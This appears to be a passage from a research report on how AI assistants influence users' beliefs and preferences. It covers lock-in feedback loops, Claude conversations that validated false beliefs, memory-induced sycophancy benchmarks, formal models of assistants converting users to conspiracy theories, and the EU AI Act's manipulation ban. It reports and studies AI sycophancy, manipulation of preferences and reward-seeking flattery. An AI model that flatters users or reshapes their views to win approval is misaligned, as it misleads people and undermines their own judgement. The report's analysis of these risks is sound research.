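*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when many people share one AI over time. Suppose Dina tells an assistant that old watches keep better time than new ones. The assistant learns from her and other users, and later repeats the idea to her. She takes this as independent support and becomes more confident. The assistant then learns from her increased confidence, so both count the same evidence twice.

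In their mathematical model, everybody estimates an unknown quantity from their own observations and from what the AI tells them. The AI gives each person's belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. With n people, the group settles on a false answer if

n × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

and reaches the truth otherwise. With 100 people, the group goes wrong once both weights exceed 0.1, so even heavy discounting may not be enough. The model assumes that nobody learns to allow for hearing their own views repeated back.

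In this model, one person's resistance does little for the group. If people trust the AI to different degrees, the condition depends on their total trust, which one sceptic among 100 typically lowers by only about 1%. A person who ignored the AI completely would still reach the truth from their own observations, but everyone else could still fail to reach it.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of this in real conversations with OpenAI's models, using a public dataset from about 167,000 users. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could test. When they followed the heaviest users, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically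 significant.

This is weak evidence of lock-in. A new version may be better at some tasks and attract different questions, and a narrower range of messages doesn't necessarily mean a narrower range of beliefs. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. Companies could test the idea better by randomly varying what their chatbots learn from users and tracking the users' opinions over time.

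### High ratings for harmful help

*Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, used Claude to look for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their own value judgements or lead them to act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort people's beliefs, made up about 1 in 1,300 conversations. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of these effects.

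Claude most often distorted people's beliefs by validating what they already thought. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Anthropic emphasises that people usually took an active part, asking Claude what to do or whether they were in the wrong. They seldom disputed the answers, and resistance can't do much for people who ask for the influence.

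The researchers then analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that someone had acted against their values or adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own, but stayed above average when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs. People can mark the chatbot down if they regret a message, but they have no reason to while they still believe something false.

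These comparisons don't show that the risky replies caused the good ratings. People rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. People who give ratings may also differ from those who don't.

Training doesn't have to follow raw ratings, however. The researchers had Claude generate 3,600 test conversations designed to invite replies that take over someone's judgement. They kept the 360 most likely to produce such replies and had Claude write 32 answers to each. They then selected answers with a preference model, a program that scores replies during training. This one was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Choosing the highest-scoring answers didn't change the share of problematic ones much. That is better than rewarding problematic answers, but such a model would do little to reduce them.

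### What the system learns from people who resist

Resistance changes the data that a system learns from, and the effect depends on how the person resists. If Dina chooses according to her own taste instead of accepting what the feed suggests, her choices become better evidence of what she wants. But if she skips clips she would enjoy, as strategic users do, the app will probably count the skips as dislike.

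That mistake can eventually change her taste as well. Suppose the feed in the toy model already matches Dina's taste, but she watches 5 percentage points less watch repair than she wants, to make room for other subjects. The feed settles about 7 points below her actual taste, which then falls by about 0.7 points a week for as long as she keeps this up.

Random behaviour may not protect people either. A user who likes and dislikes videos at random makes the data noisier, and in Glickman and Sharot's experiment noise led the AI to exaggerate a small bias. If a group's random clicks hide most of its real tastes but leave a slight lean towards one subject, a model could predict that everyone in the group prefers that subject.

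Silence is also ambiguous. A video app may treat continued watching as consent, although the viewer might be tired or unaware of the controls. Meta's heart-predicting program, by contrast, counted every reply without a heart as a failure to earn one. Only about 0.1% of replies received a heart, so nearly all replies got the same label, whether they had helped someone, bored them or led them to a decision they later regretted. *Who's in Charge?* notes that people who regret following an AI's advice may never return to say so.

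People who stop using an assistant also stop supplying data. Suppose 600 of an assistant's 1,000 users like its flattering style and 400 don't, so its approval rating is 60%. If half of the dissatisfied users leave, 600 of the remaining 800 approve, and the rating rises to 75% even though the assistant hasn't improved or changed anyone's mind. If the company trains the next version on the remaining users' ratings, that version will probably flatter people more, and more users may leave.

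In an extreme version of this, the audience of Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service typically shrank to a single type of reader. Real feedback can also change because different people start giving it, or because they rate different things. The share of rated Claude conversations that carried a moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic suggests that better models might partly explain the rise, because if people had fewer simple errors to complain about, other conversations would make up a larger share of those they rated.

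A rising approval rating could therefore mean that an assistant is serving people better, that it has changed what they want, or that the users who disliked it have left. To distinguish these, a company would need to record what people wanted before they used the assistant and ask them again later, including those who had left. It would also need to compare their answers with those of similar people who never used it.

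## How assistants could be built to respect resistance

If a company asked people what they wanted before they used its assistant and again a year later, some people would give different answers, and the company would have to decide which answer the assistant should follow. Alice, for example, told her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food, but now she wants a burger and is cross that it won't order one.

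### Which Alice to serve

One reason to serve Alice's earlier wishes is that the assistant did not shape them. But serving only those could hold people to views they have good reason to drop. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, approves of while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging those patterns. Serving Alice's present wishes respects her right to change her mind, though the assistant may have caused the change. Her future wishes will draw on more experience, but the assistant will also have had longer to shape them.

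Another option is to serve the wishes Alice would endorse on reflection. In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed aiming for what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. This is attractive in principle, but nobody can put Alice in that condition and ask her. Carroll and colleagues doubt that software could work out what she would want from her behaviour, because that would require knowing how her biases distort her choices. In practice, somebody would have to guess, and they could use the guess as an excuse to overrule her.

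### When the judge can change

Developers usually train an assistant with a fixed reward function, a formula that gives each outcome a score. Carroll and colleagues let the formula change with the person. At each step, the world is in some state s and the person is in some state of mind θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. The assistant's action a can change both. In simplified form, the assistant tries to maximise

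R_θ(s₁, a₁) + R_θ(s₂, a₂) + R_θ(s₃, a₃) + …

and designers have to decide which θ scores each step. That is the same decision as which Alice to serve.

In the main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them, so he scores a day with them at −100 and a day without them at 10. But one day with them makes him a believer, and he then scores another day with them at 100 and a day without them at −100. The totals over three days depend on which of Bob's scores we count.

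| Whose scores count | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is each day | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |

Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no plan is best by the standards of every state of mind the person could reach. They compare eight objectives, using Bob and several other examples. Derek, adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. A tired woman scrolling on her couch doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised she will want such nudges, even for times when she is tired. A reader enjoys clickbait at first, then stops trusting the recommendations.

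| What the assistant maximises | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment | Bob | It converts him, because his later approval outweighs his first objection |
| Satisfaction judged at the end | Bob | It converts him even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Satisfaction judged by starting preferences | Derek | It makes him a poet and keeps him one, though he is miserable |
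| Satisfaction judged by the preferences he would have had without it | Derek | The same, because without it he would have gone on longing to be a poet |
| Satisfaction at each moment, without altering how preferences develop | Woman on the couch | It never nudges her, though she would come to welcome it |
| Satisfaction with the next step only | Clickbait reader | It serves clickbait and loses the reader's trust |
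| Satisfaction judged by one chosen state of mind | Derek | Somebody has to choose, and choosing the ambitious Derek makes him miserable |
| Only what every state of mind prefers to having no assistant | Woman on the couch | It does nothing, because she objects while she is tired |

The last objective is Carroll and colleagues' own attempt to allow good influence. It would let a tutor change a pupil's tastes if the pupil would approve both before and after. But it blocks any action the person would object to in even one state of mind they could reach, so the assistant will often do nothing.

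They conclude that designers must either limit an assistant to cases where its help is unambiguously good, which often means it won't act, or judge which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk being wrong. Better mathematics won't remove this choice, because the examples of Bob and the woman on the couch have the same numbers. Someone who thinks the assistant should leave Bob alone but nudge the woman can't get both answers from a formula that uses only those numbers.

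### Objections and later proposals

Carroll and colleagues argue that weighing Bob's gains against his losses in the first row of his table assumes a point means the same to him before and after his conversion. A critic who says converting him is right because he gains more than he loses relies on that assumption. If the earlier Bob could raise his objection to −1,000 to protect himself, the later Bob could raise his approval in return, and the model would give no way to tell which of them was exaggerating.

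A better objection is that the numbers leave out why the two cases feel different. The woman may have signed up for a personal trainer, whereas Bob never asked for conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues accept that their model only indirectly expresses people's wishes about being influenced, and suggest letting people score changes in their own preferences. The model could then include the preferences about preferences that Franklin and colleagues described. An assistant can influence these preferences too, but it could at least ask about them before it starts.

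Kanwal and Tran want alignment research to focus on how AI systems influence the development of preferences, instead of on satisfying the preferences people have at one moment. They argue that a standard based on expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people from one that wins their compliance by changing what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) similarly criticizes personalization for targeting a user's current preferences, as the assistant infers them.

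Someone would still have to decide which ways of changing people are legitimate. But outsiders can check some features of the process, such as whether the person asked for help and whether the assistant hid its aim, while they can't check what that person would want if able to think faster.

### Training without credit for changing people

A developer can train a system to maximise only its reward for the next step, so that it gets no reward for changes in the user that bring benefits later. In Bob's case, an assistant that adds up his satisfaction over two days would leave him alone, because that would score 20 and converting him would score 0. Conversion becomes worthwhile only from the third day. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general version of this for cases in which a system can change a person's preferences once, permanently. If the change raises the person's average satisfaction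 in the long run, a system that maximises satisfaction at each moment will make it, provided it plans far enough ahead.

Short-sighted training therefore removes the incentive for slow campaigns, but not for influence that is rewarded immediately, such as flattery, which can earn a thumbs-up within a single reply. A short-sighted system also ignores long-term harms, such as the clickbait reader's loss of trust, and YouTube explored planning further ahead partly to avoid clickbait. Planning ahead is also useful for tasks such as tutoring, where an assistant has to plan a whole course and not only the next answer.

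Developers may not succeed in making a system short-sighted either. In the simple game that Krueger and colleagues tested, choosing the best-scoring learners brought back the incentive that short-sighted training was supposed to remove. Developers would have to check the whole process, including how they choose which version to release.

### Comparing with life without the assistant

The second design penalises a system for moving people's preferences away from where they would have gone without it. A penalty of this kind had some success in the 2022 simulations of recommenders. Outside a simulation, the company has to estimate what people would have wanted without the system, and for a feed it isn't clear what "without the system" means. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues assumed that a recommender that does nothing would show what a feed ranked by upvotes shows by default,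 a choice they call somewhat arbitrary.

A company could test whether its assistant shifts users' views by keeping a random group of new users on a version without personalization or memory, then asking everyone the same questions a year later. It would need to look at more than the average. Suppose 100 people rate their support for a tax at 60 out of 100, and another 100 rate theirs at 40. If a flattering assistant moves the first group to 70 and the second to 30, average support stays at 50 even though everyone has moved by 10 points.

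Even a perfect comparison with life without the assistant would show only that the assistant had changed people, not whether the change was bad. Someone whom budgeting advice keeps from falling further into debt is better off for it. A rule that penalised every such change would discourage the assistant from helping.

### Asking again later

Companies could also give less weight to what people say during a conversation and more to what they say later, somewhere else. They would need a way to contact people, including those who have stopped using the assistant, and neutral questions asked by someone other than the assistant. Asking later would also record regrets that an earlier rating can't, such as those of Claude users who sent romantic messages it had written for them.

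The persuasion experiments suggest how long to wait before asking people. About 40% of the effect of GPT-4o's arguments remained after a month, so an answer given then would still reflect some of the influence, but much less than one given immediately. Waiting longer would remove more of it, but people would also forget what the assistant did, and other events would change their minds.

Delay does not help when the change lasts. Bob the believer will still approve of the conspiracy theories next year, and Carroll and colleagues point out that regularly relearning someone's preferences may only confirm the new ones. So the company also needs Bob's answer from before he used the assistant. If the two answers conflict, it could show him both and ask which he wants the assistant to follow. He may still choose the later one, but he will know that his answer has changed.

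### Treating no as an instruction

Systems that learn from approval usually treat a refusal as a low score. A system can avoid low scores by no longer making the suggestion or by making it in a way that fewer people refuse. It can also offset low scores with high ones, as when enough watching outweighs Dina's "Not interested" presses.

If an assistant treats a refusal as an instruction, it may not take the refused action, however well that action would score. It has to record what the person refused and for how long, and ask if either is unclear. "No more watch videos" might mean tonight or for good. On TikTok, some rejected topics returned once an account began watching them again. A firm rule would have kept them away, which would suit someone trying to stop gambling but annoy someone who had changed their mind.

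Assistants can also treat a request for balance as a standing instruction that they don't negotiate. Pulipaka and colleagues gave models a standing instruction to put accuracy first, which made the models much less likely to give way under pressure. Someone should still check the quality of the arguments, because a model asked for the other side can present it badly and still have followed the instruction.

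Alice's case is harder because she gave two conflicting instructions. One compromise would let her cancel the first only after a delay, like the one Allcott and colleagues favoured for app limits, and without the assistant encouraging her to cancel. If Alice still wants the burger tomorrow, the assistant should probably order it, because her first instruction may no longer reflect what she wants.

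### What an assistant remembers

An assistant has to remember an instruction to follow it months later. But it can also learn from its memory what the user would like to hear. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as letting a user's stored beliefs or traits sway an answer that should be neutral and factual.

Several tests have found this effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested 14 models by putting a one-paragraph user profile directly before a question. When the profile matched the person asking, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 percentage points. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The matching profile had less effect when 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of other text separated it from the question.

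*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) compared stored profiles with past conversations. The table shows how much agreement sycophancy increased with each.

| Model | With a memory profile | With past conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 2% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 16% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No significant change | 25% |

These models are now old, and the pattern differs between them. GPT 5.1 showed no increase from either. Artificial conversations unrelated to the user also raised agreement in some models, by up to 15%, so removing personal details from memory may not be enough.

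The way software creates memories can also make an assistant more sycophantic. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three memory systems with five models, using conversations in which a user expressed a misconception. Models were more sycophantic with the memory systems than when given the chat history, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts to store. A plausible reason is that extraction separates a claim from the reply to it. If Dina says old watches keep better time than new ones and the assistant corrects her, the memory may keep only her belief. As lightweight remedies, the researchers proposed including the assistant's side of the conversation and storing a summary of the history.

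Some memories should guide the reply, so deleting all of them would be a crude solution. An assistant should remember Alice's health problems when she asks for a recipe and ignore her politics when she asks about inflation figures. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether assistants can tell when to use a memory and when to suppress, update or limit it.

Users could do some of this themselves if the assistant showed them what it had stored and let them correct or delete it. Deleting a belief would have to remove it from every profile and summary, and the assistant mustn't quietly infer it again from the next conversation. Editing would then fix errors and outdated opinions, but it wouldn't stop an assistant from agreeing with whatever the user had just said, or reverse any change in the user. The five memory studies tested models, not people, so they don't show how often users would check what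 was stored or whether those who did would be less influenced.

A good memory page would also date each entry and separate what people said from what the assistant guessed. "In March, Alice asked me to refuse fast food" is useful evidence of what she wanted, whereas "Alice enjoys fast food" may reflect the assistant's own influence on her.

### Who should do the work

All these designs require effort from companies, and some people would rather teach users to protect themselves. Their best evidence is Orchinik and Rand's warning, a few sentences that cut opinion change by about half. It needed no cooperation from the company and would work just as well on a chatbot that regulators can't reach. But warnings about flattery and biased autocomplete had no detectable effect on people's views, and people have to remember a lesson every time it applies.

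Changes to the product protect even people who have never heard of sycophancy. Costello and colleagues made chatbots much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories just by telling them to be accurate. But companies may not want such changes. Meta's chatbot earned more hearts after its developers trained it to do so, and Carroll and colleagues note that commercial incentives often conflict with users' well-being. The eight objectives they examine go wrong even when the designer cares only about the user.

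The case for law is that companies are reluctant to respect users' choices and that people can't always protect themselves by being vigilant. Even when researchers told people to protect their privacy, many still gave up data to dark patterns, and Meta made its Dutch users' choice of feed persist only after a court ordered it to. But a law has to define the influence it forbids, and the European Union's attempt shows how hard that is.

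### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI since 2 February 2025, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, also from February 2025, list four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system in the EU.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
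- These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
- The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be.

The ban is broad in some ways. A company doesn't have to intend the manipulation, and the guidelines mention systems that learn manipulative techniques because these earn approval from human raters. The ban can also apply when people know about the influence but can't resist it, so a warning label doesn't automatically excuse a company. In one of the Commission's examples, which is close to Alice's case, a well-being chatbot that exploits users' weaknesses and leads them into seriously unhealthy habits could break the law even if its maker meant it to do the opposite.

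Because the ban requires significant harm, it excludes much of what this report has described. It probably doesn't cover Dina's feed, since a taste for old watches is unlikely to harm her significantly. Nor does it probably cover a companion app that uses a humanlike manner to keep people engaged, provided the app isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Incidental manipulation is also exempt if the company has taken suitable precautions. To apply the third condition, a regulator has to judge what people would have decided without the system, which is the same problem the designs above face. The guidelines make this easier by accepting evidence that the system is likely to change people's decisions.

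User controls count in a company's favour. The Commission gives personalized recommendations based on transparent algorithms and user controls as an example of lawful persuasion. But the experiments on controls suggest that people can have a working control and still be influenced as much as before. A regulator could ask for evidence that the controls reduce influence, not just that they exist.

Companies that break the ban on manipulation face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes enforcement as highly fragmented. The European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the ban. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the new bans that took effect on 2 December 2026 concern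 sexual images and leave the rule on manipulation unchanged.

Consumer law may reach more ordinary cases, because it has no threshold of significant harm. On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would replace the main EU directive on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty specific obligations. The Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions on the proposal (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome many of its ideas but leave open whether it would protect people well enough from AI agents.

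The argument over responsibility extends to the proposal itself. Michael McGrath, the commissioner in charge, promised "more choice and control for consumers", according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026), and the Commission wants people to be able to switch off features such as endless scrolling. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) credits the Commission with serious work, including an estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in consumer harm a year. But she argues that the Commission still leaves too much to users.

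The evidence on defaults supports her. People tend to keep whatever a company has preselected, even when they know about it, and hardly any teenagers used Meta's optional break feature. If endless scrolling is on by default, most people will leave it on. A rule that made companies start with it off would leave people just as free to choose, because anyone who wanted it could turn it on.
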